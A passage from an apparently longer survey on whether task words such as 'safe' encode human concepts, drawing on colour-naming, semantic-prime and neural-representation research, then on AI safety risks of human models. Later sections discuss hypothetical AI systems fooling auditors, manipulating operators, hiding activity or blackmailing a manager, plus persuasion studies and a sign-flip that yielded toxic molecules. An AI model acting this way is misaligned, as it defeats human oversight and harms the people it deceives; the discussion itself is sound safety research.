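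An agent's list of tools is also a menu, but the agent chooses from it, not the user. Suppose an email service gives an agent a tool that deletes messages and none that archives them. A user who asks the agent to clear her inbox may lose messages that she only wanted out of sight. She can ask the agent to archive them, but the programmer who wrote the list gave it no way to do so.

### What the program behind the menu has to contain

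The Coordinator needed only its diagram of conversation states to produce the right menus. In the program, a "promise" was a move from one state to another, although a correct definition of an ordinary promise would have to mention people. If someone had replaced all the labels with codes, an outsider could still have worked out that two parties take turns and that one can back out of what it has agreed to, but not what people promise each other or why they want it.

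The same is true of the permissions in Yan's experiment. Before the study began, the researchers had assigned every action to a category or to none, so a program could apply a participant's rules by looking up each action in a table, without any information about why people mind losing a file.

A table doesn't cover tools that nobody has classified yet, so Yan also built a version in which a language model reads a tool's description and assigns the categories. On 100 tools that were new to it, the model matched people's main label for the action, such as "delete", 90 per cent of the time, and their full set of labels 69 per cent of the time. Language models hold a great deal of information about people, and the experiment doesn't show how much of it the task required. Much simpler methods, such as matching keywords, did worse, but Yan didn't test a system that had learned about software and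 nothing about its users.

Menus strongly support the origin claim, but they don't settle the information claim, because designers can use their knowledge of human interests without putting much of it into the machine. A chemistry system meant to contain little information about people could receive only a number from 1 to 8 from the laboratory's form. That number would carry at most 3 bits about the customer, and the system would need no language model to interpret her words. The laboratory would still have to decide which test each number stood for, and the customer who fishes in the river would have to persuade someone to add a ninth option.

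## Experiments comparing the categories of people and of neural networks

Manufacturers dye engine coolant green, orange or pink, so "fetch the green coolant" is a plausible task. If "green" follows a division in the world that any observer would notice, most human languages should have a similar word, and so might other animals or machines that learn to communicate. If people instead divide colours to suit their needs, societies with different needs should divide them differently. Researchers have tested both predictions and compared how people and neural networks group everyday objects.

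### Colour words in 130 languages

In the World Color Survey, fieldworkers showed 330 coloured chips to about 24 speakers of each of 110 unwritten languages. The speakers named every chip and then picked the best example of each colour term. The survey extended Brent Berlin and Paul Kay's 1969 study of 20 other languages.

The results show a lot of agreement between languages. *What we talk about when we talk about colors* (Twomey, Roberts and colleagues, 2021) reports that a language with two main colour terms typically has one for white, red and yellow and another for black, green and blue. A language with three typically has a separate term for white. Vagla and Martu-Wangka are unrelated languages spoken nearly 14,000 kilometres apart, yet each has six basic colour terms and they divide the chips in almost the same way.

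There are exceptions. Lindsey, Brown and colleagues (2016), in *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed*, studied hunter-gatherers in Tanzania who left many color chips unnamed and disagreed about what to call most of the others. The familiar categories appeared only when the researchers compared how individual speakers used their terms. Many other languages have one word for green and blue, which linguists call "grue" (unrelated to Goodman's word). One explanation is that strong sunlight yellows the lens of the eye. Critics answer that the brain corrects for a yellowed lens, and that differences in what people need to talk about explain the pattern more simply. In their reply, Josserand, Meeussen and colleagues (2023) accept that both points are important.

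### Colour naming as compression

Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, proposed that languages balance two costs. With too few colour words, listeners often misunderstand. With too many, speakers have to keep track of distinctions that they rarely use. In their model, a speaker has a meaning *m* in mind and says a word *w*, and the listener uses the word to guess the colour *u*. The best vocabulary makes this quantity as small as possible:

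$$F_\beta = I(M;W) - \beta\, I(W;U)$$

The first term is complexity, the number of bits that the words preserve about the speaker's exact meaning. The second is accuracy, the number of bits that they give the listener about the colour, and *β* sets the weight of accuracy relative to complexity. A language that uses the same word for all colours scores zero on both.

Need enters through *p*(*m*), which is how often speakers have to communicate each meaning:

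$$I(M;W) = \sum_{m,w} p(m)\,q(w \mid m)\,\log_2 \frac{q(w \mid m)}{q(w)}$$

Here *q*(*w* | *m*) is the probability that a speaker with meaning *m* says *w*, and *q*(*w*) is how often she says *w* overall. The accuracy term also depends on *p*(*m*).

The best vocabulary can change with how often speakers mention each colour, even if the world and their eyesight stay the same. Suppose there are only four colours, everyone sees them perfectly, and a language has two words. Complexity and accuracy are then equal, so if *β* is above 1 the best vocabulary is the one that conveys the most bits. If speakers mention all four colours equally often, the best vocabulary has two colours per word and conveys 1 bit. If they mention red half the time and each of the others a sixth of the time, the best vocabulary gives red its own word and groups the other three under the second. This also conveys 1 bit,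 while pairing red with another colour conveys only about 0.92.

The model also contains information about human vision, because Zaslavsky and colleagues represented each chip as a small cloud of similar colours in CIELAB, a colour space in which the distance between nearby points roughly matches how different they look to people.

For the real languages, the best value of *β* averaged 1.03, and every language was close to the theoretical limit. To check that the limit wasn't too easy to approach, the researchers made 39 altered versions of each language by shifting all its colour boundaries around the spectrum. About 93 per cent of the languages did better than all of their altered versions. The model's main failure was predicting that a language with very few colour words should have a prominent one for yellow, when the real ones have words for black, white and red instead.

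A colour vocabulary is efficient only for a particular set of needs, so its efficiency doesn't imply that colour words follow the world. Zaslavsky and colleagues estimated a single *p*(*m*) for all languages from the naming data and tested it on languages left out of the estimate. When they instead assumed that people need all colours equally, the average mismatch between real and predicted languages rose from 0.18 to 0.39, on a scale from 0 for identical naming patterns to 1 for unrelated ones.

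*Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes similar analyses of grammatical person, tense, and words like "this" and "that". These domains are further from physics than colour is, but none includes words like "safe".

### Needs that differ between societies

Twomey and colleagues estimated a separate set of needs for each of 130 languages. For each language, they took the chips that speakers had picked as the best examples of each term and found the most even distribution of needs that would make those choices efficient. They then used that distribution to predict how speakers would name all the other chips. They did not use the naming data to estimate the needs, so they could test the predictions against it.

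On average, speakers needed to refer to some colours, such as bright yellows and reds, up to 36 times as often as others, such as brown and pastel blue-green. Using these estimated needs instead of assuming equal needs improved the predictions for 84 per cent of the 110 languages in the World Color Survey. The colours needed most tend to be those of ripe fruit that primates eat, which suggests that some of the needs are much older than any language.

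Needs also varied between societies. The typical language differed from the average by 9.9 units of colour distance, almost as much as the average differed from equal need for every colour (11.2 units). Needs were about 8 per cent more similar between communities in the same ecological region, and about 3 per cent less similar with each tenfold increase in the distance between them. Belonging to the same language family made no significant difference. Most of the variation remains unexplained.

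"Need" here is inferred from vocabularies, since nobody recorded how often people in these communities mentioned each colour. The method also assumes that speakers use their basic colour terms about equally often. If this is wrong for some language, the error could look like an unusual need.

Still, the method is a way to infer something about people from their colour words, and the outsider in this reference's test of the thesis has to do the same with task words. The inference from colour words is modest. An outsider would need a map of how colours look to human eyes to learn even that a community often talks about red things, and he still could not tell whether it eats them, fears them or decorates with them.

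### Wierzbicka's universal word meanings

The linguists Anna Wierzbicka and Cliff Goddard propose a list of about 65 meanings, called semantic primes, that cannot be broken down further. The list includes "good", "bad", "want", "people", "do", "happen", "because" and "if". They claim that every language has a word, phrase or word-part for each prime, and that people can explain every other word by paraphrasing it in primes.

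In that style, "safe" might come out roughly like this (the paraphrase is only an illustration):

> If people do something with this thing, something bad will not happen to these people because of it.

If Wierzbicka is right, this supports the meaning claim for "safe", because the paraphrase has to use "people" and "bad". But the paraphrase contains almost no information about what is bad for people. It would fit equally well for a species that thrives on antifreeze and dies in fresh air, if "people" referred to that species.

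There are several objections to the list:

- **Coverage.** Linguists have checked the full list in detail in a few dozen languages, out of about 7,000.
- **Apparent exceptions.** Daniel Everett reported in 2005 that Pirahã, spoken in the Brazilian Amazon, has no numbers and no word for "all", although "one", "two" and "all" are on the list.
- **Flexible matching.** A defender can answer that a Pirahã word has two meanings and that one of them is the prime. This may be true, but if researchers may always divide a word's meaning in this way, it becomes hard to say what would refute the list.
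- **Loose paraphrases.** The paraphrase of "safe" above says nothing about how likely the harm is. It would call a coolant unsafe if it injured one mechanic in a billion, unlike the engineering definition.

The list has also grown from 14 items in 1972. This suggests that the choice of items depends partly on the compilers' judgment, though the growth is not a fault in itself.

Colour words are not on the list. Wierzbicka denies that "colour" is a universal concept and cites Warlpiri, an Australian language that has no general word for it. Twomey and colleagues found that estimating needs brought little or no improvement for some languages, including Warlpiri. They suggest that their assumptions or their colour chips may not suit such languages. Wierzbicka would presumably object to asking Warlpiri speakers to name the chips at all.

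Even a perfect list of human universals wouldn't show whether non-human systems share them. All humans have bodies, can be hurt and live among others, so every human language might need words for "bad" and "people" for reasons that wouldn't apply to a system built for chemistry.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Minyoung Huh and colleagues, proposes that as neural networks become more capable, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. The name refers to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who see only the shadows of real things.

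A network represents each input as a list of numbers, so researchers can measure which inputs it places close together. Huh and colleagues took about a thousand captioned pictures from Wikipedia, gave the pictures to vision networks and the captions to language models, and checked how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both networks. Better language models agreed more with the vision networks. The highest score was about 0.16, so roughly one or two neighbours in ten matched. Huh and colleagues acknowledged that it was unclear whether this was strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement.

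Several papers have since disputed what such scores show. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) describes two ways larger networks can look more alike by accident.

1. *Width.* Some measures compare the whole arrangement of inputs at once. With more numbers per input, even unrelated networks get higher scores on them. Counting shared neighbours has much less of this problem. With *n* inputs and *k* neighbours, chance gives a score of *k*/(*n* − 1), which is about 0.01 for the Wikipedia pictures.
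2. *Depth.* Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers allow 2,304, so a deeper pair has more chances of a lucky match.

To correct for both, they shuffled one network's inputs, so that a picture of a dog might be paired with the caption for a bridge. They repeated this many times, recorded the best match each time, and counted a real score only if it was higher than nearly all the shuffled ones. After this correction, the evidence that whole arrangements converge largely disappeared. Different networks still placed the same inputs near each other, but not at matching distances. Gröger and colleagues named this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student.

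Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction for picking the best layer can itself remove the trend in whole arrangements, so whether the arrangements converge remains open. They also point out that Huh and colleagues claimed a very demanding kind of agreement but supported it with shared neighbours, one of the least demanding kinds. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" but says there is no consensus on what the networks are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similarities between networks.

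Two networks can represent the same things as similar but draw category boundaries in different places, and this distinction matters for task words. For example, both might represent ethylene glycol, which is toxic, as similar to propylene glycol, which manufacturers put in food. That similarity wouldn't make either network classify only propylene glycol as "safe".

### How people and models group objects

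Three studies from 2025 compare networks with people directly. Two of them used a game in which the player sees three objects, such as a hammer, a saw and a banana, and picks the odd one out. Researchers can summarise millions of such choices by giving each object a short list of scores, one for each dimension. If $\mathbf{x}_i$ is the list for object *i*, the chance that a player keeps *i* and *j* together and rejects *k* is

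$$\frac{e^{\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}_j}}{e^{\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}_j}+e^{\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}_k}+e^{\mathbf{x}_j\cdot\mathbf{x}_k}}$$

A computer adjusts the scores until they predict the choices well. People can then work out what a dimension stands for, such as food or animals, by looking at the objects that score highest on it.

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Changde Du and colleagues used 1,854 objects in the game. They collected about 4.7 million choices from a language model given descriptions of the objects, and as many from a model that could also process pictures. They could summarise each model's choices with 66 dimensions, most of which were easy to interpret and similar to those from people's choices. People used both the appearance and the meaning of the objects, whereas the models relied more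 on meaning.

Florian Mahner and colleagues, in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, used the same 1,854 objects but a different kind of network, one trained to classify photographs. They calculated its choices from its internal responses to pictures. Its dimensions were mostly about appearance, while people's were mostly about what kind of thing the object was. Some of the network's dimensions, such as one for animals, seemed to match human ones but included images that people wouldn't put there.

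A network's categories seem to depend heavily on how it was trained. The models that learned from human text grouped objects by meaning, while the network that learned only to label photographs grouped them more by appearance. If the world alone determined the categories, this difference would probably be smaller.

The third study, *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), by Chen Shani and colleagues, tests whether models balance compression against meaning as people do. It uses ratings from psychology experiments of the 1970s, in which people judged how typical an item was of a category. People say that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. The data cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. Shani and colleagues grouped the items using the lists of numbers that represent them in more than 30 language models, then compared the groups with the human categories. The groups matched the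 categories much better than chance, but the models' numbers reflected typicality only weakly.

Shani and colleagues then scored the categories with a formula similar to the one for colours, which gives better scores to simpler groupings and worse scores to groups of dissimilar items. The models' groups scored better than people's. The researchers conclude that models compress information heavily, while people keep details that are useful in varied situations.

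Human colour words were found to be almost perfectly efficient under a formula that includes human perception and an estimate of what people need to talk about. Shani and colleagues' formula includes neither, so human categories may look wasteful mainly because it leaves out what they are for. Their comparison probably also favours the models, because it measures similarity using the models' own numbers.

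### What networks inherit from people

In all these comparisons, the networks learned from text that people wrote or photographs that people took, so a network's categories may match a person's only because the network copied them from people. Even the 1,854 objects in the odd-one-out game came from a list of English nouns for things that one can photograph, so neither people nor networks had to sort anything that English has no name for.

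*Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that models that process both pictures and text agreed well with people on typical colours but much less on others. The models also gave the same colour different names on different objects, and showed a strong bias towards English and Chinese, the languages best represented in their training data. This bias suggests that they inherited their colour categories partly from human language, since learning from light alone would not favour Chinese over Vagla.

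Models can also easily learn a concept of a person from text, though it is not equally prominent in every model. *Asking without Telling* (Michael, Botha and Tenney, 2020) trained a small program to detect whether a phrase in a sentence was a name, using a language model's numerical representations. The program also divided the names into groups, without being told what kinds of name there were. The names of people formed a clear group when the language model was ELMo, but were grouped with places and nationalities when it was BERT.

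A better test would use observers who have never learned from people. Macaques come close for colour, because they see colours almost exactly as we do but have no language. Garside, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *The origin of color categories*, showed four macaques a coloured disc, hid it briefly, and rewarded them for picking the same colour from four options. If an animal has a category such as "blue", its mistakes should lean towards the middle of the blues. People's mistakes in such tasks lean towards four colours.

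After 209,456 trials, the four monkeys at first seemed to share two colour categories, peach and teal. In a more careful analysis, uneven spacing between the test colours explained this pattern better. One monkey had a category of its own, but no category was common to all four. Garside and colleagues conclude that shared colour categories require something like language.

This is good evidence that eyes alone don't produce our colour words. It is weaker evidence about needs, because the experiment rewarded the monkeys only for exact matches, which gave them no reason to group colours. The sample of four monkeys was also small.

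Other researchers have had networks invent colour words. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (2021), one network was shown a colour and sent a symbol, and another had to pick that colour rather than a different one. The networks learned from this game, not from human text, and developed vocabularies that balanced complexity and accuracy much as human languages do. The researchers also changed the networks' needs by varying how similar the two colours could be. This changed the complexity of the vocabularies, as one would expect if categories follow needs.

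The networks were still subject to some human influence, because the colours were given in CIELAB coordinates, which encode human colour vision. *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity*, a similar study from 2025, also used Zaslavsky and colleagues' estimate of how often each colour comes up. Experiments that build in human perception and human needs in this way can show that compression leads to human-like words, but not that an alien would arrive at them.

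Comparisons with systems trained on physical data are rare. The closest is probably *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, by Sathya Edamadaka and colleagues (2025), which compared nearly 60 models of molecules, materials and proteins. The models were trained on different kinds of data, such as chemical formulas written as text and the positions of atoms. The better models had similar representations of structures like those in their training data. For very different structures, nearly all the models produced representations that contained little information.

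That result fits the hypothesis that the physical world leads different learners to the same description, at least for molecules similar to those in their training data. But chemists chose which molecules to put in the databases, and the study compared models with each other, not with the words that people use. It didn't test whether any of the models separated coolants from other substances. Huh and colleagues had also warned that narrow systems, such as one that predicts protein structures and one that steers a car, might not converge. The same could be true of a domain-restricted AI and the people who give it tasks.

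### Which task words the experiments cover

| Task words | What researchers have compared |
|---|---|
| "green", "red" | Names across 130 languages, monkeys' mistakes, and words that networks invented |
| "apple", "hammer" | Which objects people and models put together, but not where they draw boundaries |
| "good", "bad", "want", "people" | Whether human languages have words for them |
| "minus 40 degrees" | Nothing directly, though models of matter agree about some molecules |
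| "useful", "safe", "complete" | Nothing |

Many nouns in household task languages such as BEHAVIOR-1K name objects, like "apple" and "hammer", so the results for objects apply fairly well to them. But there is the least evidence for the words in the coolant request that matter most to the thesis.

"Safe" is harder to test than "green", partly because researchers can show the same colour chip to anyone, but a substance is safe only for someone in particular. To test "safe" in the same way, they would have to compare observers who are harmed by different things. Chocolate, for example, can poison a dog in amounts that a person would eat for dessert. If dogs had a language whose words followed their needs, their word for "safe" would probably exclude chocolate, and an outsider who compared their vocabulary with a human one could tell which was the dogs'.

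## General concepts of humans and models of particular people as safety risks

General human concepts, such as "safe to touch", refer to people or their purposes without describing any individual. A chemistry system might learn from its vocabulary that acid burns skin, but it can't use that fact about people to predict what anyone will say or do. A model of a particular person lets a system predict the behavior of one identifiable person. Between these two cases, a system can predict how people usually react but has no information about anyone in particular.

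Kumar and Garrabrant's 2019 post *Thoughts on Human Models* gives six reasons to worry about AI systems that contain human models. Kumar and Garrabrant are mostly thinking of systems that predict what people would approve of. Whether a single concept of humans could cause the same problems depends on the danger.

### Bugs and threats

A developer's mistake could make a system meant for one limited task pursue some objective without limit. In that case, Kumar and Garrabrant would prefer an abstract objective, such as solving puzzles, to one close to human preferences, because the mistake might be a minus sign where there should be a plus. With the wrong sign, a puzzle solver produces bad solutions, while a chemistry system whose objective includes "safe to touch" looks for substances that injure people.

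A general concept of humans is enough to create this danger. In 2022, the drug discovery researcher Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported deliberately reversing a sign in their software so that it rewarded molecules it predicted would be toxic, instead of penalising them. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers did not make any of them. The software had no information about what people think or want. Facts about liver enzymes could therefore help a faulty machine poison people, even though they wouldn't help it deceive anyone.

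Threats are a less obvious problem. If an AI system accurately encodes human values and cares about them, an outsider can try to control it by threatening what it values. For example, he could threaten to injure ten mechanics unless it gives him a formula. The system needs only the concept of injury to be able to care about the mechanics' safety. But the threat works only if the system cares about injuries in general and can work out that he may do what he says. A program that only uses "safe" to cross substances off a list meets neither condition, so this danger depends more on what a system cares about than on how much it knows about people.

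### Less independent audits

Kumar and Garrabrant imagine an AI system that designs mass transit for a new city, with people reviewing the design before it is built. If the system has no human model, a design that looks good probably is good, but a system with a human model may have found a design that appeals to the reviewers.

Some invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose one design in ten is good, and the auditors approve all the good designs and a share *q* of the bad ones. Then

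$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{approved}) = \frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9\,q}$$

If *q* is 0.1, about 53 per cent of approved designs are good. If the system learns what impresses auditors and *q* rises to 0.9, the figure falls to 11 per cent, hardly better than with no audit. Kumar and Garrabrant compare such a system to a student who prepares for a test by studying past tests instead of the subject.

A system without human models can still end up fooling its auditors. When auditors reject a design, engineers change the system and try again, which favours versions whose flaws nobody notices. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is much weaker than it is for systems with human models, because it acts only when people revise the system, not throughout the system's search for a design.

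Even a general concept like "safe to touch", which contains no information about which charts impress a committee, can make an audit less independent if the system and the auditor got it from the same source. A system that learned "safe" from a toxicology laboratory's verdicts learned to predict the laboratory's results, including the wrong ones. If those results came from rats, for example, the system would underestimate how poisonous ethylene glycol is to people, and an auditor who ran another test on rats would make the same error. An auditor who used human kidney cells might catch it.

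### Manipulation, simulated minds and unexpected agents

The remaining dangers seem to require more than a general concept of humans. A system that knows only what burns skin, for example, can't infer whether a guard will forget to lock a door. According to Kumar and Garrabrant, a good psychological model of people would make it much easier for a system to break into computers, hide what it is doing or manipulate its operators, because the system could infer which mistakes people might make and which loopholes they might overlook.

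"Mind crime" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for mistreating beings with moral standing that exist inside a computation. If a system simulated a person in enough detail, the simulation itself might suffer. A formula for skin burns wouldn't suffer, and a statistical forecast of how a town will vote probably wouldn't either. Mind crime therefore seems to require a far more detailed model of a person than manipulation does.

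Modeling people could produce unexpected agents because people make plans. To predict a planner, a system may search through many possible planners and end up running one that pursues its own goals. Checking whether a liquid is safe to touch doesn't require predicting a planner. Kumar and Garrabrant think human models make such agents only slightly more likely.

### A scale of human modelling

*Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) is an edited conversation in which Garrabrant and Rohin Shah returned to the subject. Garrabrant gave a reason that was not in the 2019 post. He thought that after perhaps 20 years of work, people might be able to look inside a very capable system and tell whether it was thinking about physics or about humans. He had no hope that they could tell whether a system thinking about humans meant to manipulate or help them. If he is right, a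 ban on all human modelling would be easier to enforce than a ban on only the harmful kind.

A total ban would also make borderline cases more important. An inspector who found that the coolant system contained information about skin would have to decide whether the ban covered it.

Shah preferred to use a scale from 0 to 10. He mainly argued that a system's place on the scale depends mostly on its task, and much less on whether it learns from human feedback. Even with human teachers, a physics system might learn little about people, while a marketing system would have to learn a lot.

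Garrabrant and Shah were discussing iterated distillation and amplification, a method in which people, with help from AI systems, train a series of increasingly capable ones. Garrabrant objected that the teaching matters as well as the task. The teachers are supposed to supervise how a system reaches its answers, and he thought this supervision would convey much of what is distinctive about humans even if the task did not. Shah accepted the point and said he had begun with a stronger claim.

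When a system works on coolants, a thermometer can show whether a liquid froze, and this feedback on a result contains almost nothing about people. If a chemist instead marks each step of the system's reasoning as sensible or silly, her marks also show what chemists find convincing, how much detail they can follow and what they tend to miss.

Shah guessed that feedback on the process might multiply the information about humans in a physics system by ten but add only about one per cent in sales or marketing. He said he had made up the ten, and the one per cent was also only an illustration. The two increases could be the same size in bits. If a physics task involves 100 bits about people, a tenfold increase adds 900 bits, and if a marketing task involves 90,000 bits, one per cent is also 900.

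Garrabrant also said he didn't want to use mutual information to decide whether a system models humans. Someone in the audience had said this test was too easy to meet and suggested counting only the information about people that remains once the system knows physics and other background facts. The boiling point of water would then not count, even though people's bodies are full of water, but a threshold for tolerable risk still would.

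### The behaviorist genie

Yudkowsky's "behaviorist genie" could model machines in full detail but minds only in approved ways. The name refers to psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who avoided talking about what goes on inside people's heads. Such a genie would have a fixed limit somewhere on Shah's scale. Its builders could presumably approve the concept "safe to touch" without approving a theory of what makes guards careless.

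Arbital outlines two designs for a genie. In one, the genie can modify itself, and it has to notice when a problem is becoming one about minds and send it to the approved models. In the other, the genie can't improve itself, and its builders know all its algorithms and limit what it can do. People could approve each new subject before the genie began work on it, but they would have to check every proposal, even if the genie made one every second.

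The genie would avoid several problems, including mind crime and the manipulation of its programmers. It would still need most of the other safety work that an unrestricted AI needs. The restriction would also rule out some obvious ways to learn what its users want, even when they give it a single command.

In a comment on the entry, the AI researcher Paul Christiano found it hard to imagine developers who could control an AI system only until it started thinking about people. He thought such a failure would be a sign of something deeply wrong, which would probably cause trouble in some other way. This is a fair objection to treating the restriction as a complete solution, but a weaker one to using it as one precaution among several, because a system with a serious fault could probably do less damage if it couldn't predict its operators.

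A reader of the conversation between Garrabrant and Shah suggested a similar limit, under which an AI could do physical tasks of any complexity but would understand people no better than a five-year-old does. Many five-year-olds can tell a convincing lie, so the limit might have to be lower. A crude model of people may not be safe either. A shopkeeper doesn't need a theory of his customers' minds to sell more sweets by putting them beside the till.

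### From general knowledge to a particular person

Research suggests that it would be hard to permit general knowledge of people while prohibiting models of individuals, because a language model with enough general knowledge can work out a good deal about someone from a few paragraphs of their writing.

In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues gave language models real Reddit comments and asked them to infer attributes of the writers, such as location, age, sex and income. In one of their examples, someone complains about waiting at a junction to make a "hook turn", a manoeuvre for which Melbourne is well known. The best model, GPT-4, was right about 85 per cent of the time on its first guess and 95 per cent of the time within three guesses. The correct answers came from human readers who had studied the same profiles, so the scores measure how often the model agreed with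 careful people and can't show whether it found anything they had missed. The model was far cheaper and faster than the human readers.

Batuhan Tömekçe and colleagues (2024) found that models could make similar inferences from photographs in which nobody appears. In 2026 Simon Lermen and colleagues used language models to match anonymous accounts with the same people's other accounts. In their best result, they found 68 per cent of the true matches, and 90 per cent of the matches they claimed were correct. Staab and colleagues have used the same ability to protect people, by having a model rewrite a text until it can no longer guess who wrote it.

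Even if developers removed every name and personal record from the training data, the resulting system could still form a model of a person as soon as she typed something. If an engineer asks a language model for a truck coolant that works at minus 40 degrees, the language model might infer that she works in Siberia or northern Canada and that her employer runs a mine. A system with knowledge of only chemistry would infer nothing about her from the same request.

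### Persuasion with and without personal information

Experiments show how much more persuasive a system becomes when it has information about an individual. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate online with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents also received the participant's gender, age, education, employment, ethnicity and political affiliation (Gizmodo, *AI Gets Really Good at Debating When It Knows Who You Are*).

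When GPT-4 had this information, it was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64.4 per cent of the pairs where the two were not equally persuasive. Its odds of moving a participant towards its side were 81 per cent higher (95 per cent confidence interval 26 to 161). Both figures express the same result, since odds of 1.81 to 1 equal a probability of 64.4 per cent. Gizmodo mistakenly reported that the AI was "64.4% more persuasive".

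*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the study, reports that GPT-4's advantage over people was smaller without the personal information and not statistically significant (p = 0.31). This suggests that the information helped but doesn't establish it, because one result can be significant and another not even when the difference between them is no larger than chance would produce. Measuring what the information adds requires a direct comparison between GPT-4 with it and GPT-4 without it.

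Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, made that comparison in experiments with 76,977 British adults. Nineteen language models tried to change people's opinions on 707 political issues. The researchers personalised the conversations by putting a participant's opinion and her reasons for it into the model's instructions, by training models on conversations labelled with such details, or by using a second model to choose the reply most likely to persuade her. The last two methods also used nine facts about her, such as her age and party.

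| What the researchers compared | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Personal information, against none | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, against "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies, with open models | 2.32 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, against an older one | 3.50 |

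Opinions moved by 9.4 points in the average setting, and personal information contributed about a twentieth of that. No method of personalisation added more than one point.

These figures exclude the effect of what a model learns about someone during a conversation. Another comparison in the study gives a rough upper limit on that effect. A conversation with GPT-4o was 2.94 points, or 41 per cent, more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message written by GPT-4o, so the message moved opinions by about 7 points. Even if the whole advantage of conversation came from adapting to the individual, adaptation would account for less than a third of the conversation's total effect for GPT-4o, and about a third for GPT-4.5. The true share is probably smaller, because conversations also gave people more facts to consider.

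Facts seem to have mattered most. Across strategies, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Strategies that depend more on psychology, such as restating an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. But only 62 per cent of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

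In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that language models out-persuaded elite debaters by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In a separate test, people who had talked to a model gave about 15 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than people who had talked to a canvasser.

The researchers then used the AI that had beaten the debaters to coach them, which left a gap of 4.1 points. The gap disappeared when the researchers made the models write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. These limits also reduced checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. The models' advantage therefore seems to come from how much they can say, not from a deeper understanding of the person they are talking to.

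When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

If these results apply elsewhere, banning models of particular people would remove little of the risk of mass persuasion, because most of it comes from general skill. That skill is much more than a few concepts like "safe to touch", however, since all the models in the experiment had learned from enormous amounts of human text. A chemistry system that had a dozen human concepts but couldn't hold a conversation could hardly have taken part.

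Knowing the individual may matter more for other kinds of influence. The participants were talking to strangers about public policy, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that friends and doctors may be more persuasive because their listeners already trust them. Blackmail is a clearer case, because blackmailing a laboratory manager requires knowing something about that manager. Personal details would help a system more in getting one operator to open a door than in shifting public opinion by a few points.

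### Removing a field of knowledge from training data

Kumar and Garrabrant suggested that an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual environment would be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. They argued for this but did not test it. Others have since tested the related method of removing one field from a language model's training data.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered documents about dangerous biology out of the training data for language models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject, with no noticeable loss in unrelated abilities. The knowledge was also hard to restore, even with 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of the relevant material. But the models could still use such information when a prompt included it.

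Neil Rathi and Alec Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. For their largest models, they estimated that this was equivalent to cutting the computing power spent on learning medicine 7,000-fold. This is a closer comparison for the coolant system, because much of the information needed to judge what is "safe" comes from medicine. It also shows that a filter could remove too much, since a chemistry system that knew no toxicology would be less able to avoid making a nerve agent by accident, even though it would also be less able to make one after a bug.

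Neither team tried to remove knowledge of people. That would probably be much harder than removing dangerous biology, which takes up a small and fairly recognisable part of human writing, while information about people is nearly everywhere. A chemistry paper that calls a result "surprising" shows what chemists expected, and an instruction on a safety sheet to wash your hands shows that workers sometimes forget. Filtering out novels, biographies, psychology textbooks and online arguments might greatly weaken a model's ability to predict reactions, but removing every trace of human interests would leave hardly any text.

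Developers could train a system on molecular structures and measurements, without any text. That system wouldn't understand English, so the engineer would have to write her request in a formal language. The language's vocabulary would be one of the few ways information about humans could get in, and people could inspect it. If the developers let her add a long explanation of why her mechanics dislike the current coolant, they would need something that could read it, and the result with prompts suggests that filtering alone might not stop a model from using what it read.

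### What avoiding human models would cost

Shah's main reply to Kumar and Garrabrant was that systems without human models would be much less useful, which he supported with the argument about bits. He also thought some examples of safety work without human models were misleading. He argued that impact measures and formal specifications seem not to need human models because people usually discuss only their safety, and that making most such systems useful as well would require adding information about what people want.

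Developers would also have to refrain from building the more useful systems. Shah thought this would take either very strong global coordination or a single developer with a large lead, and he considered the second unlikely. One reader of the later conversation asked what would stop companies from using whatever method gave the best results for the lowest price. Shah answered that he and Garrabrant both knew about those incentives and probably agreed on how strong they were.

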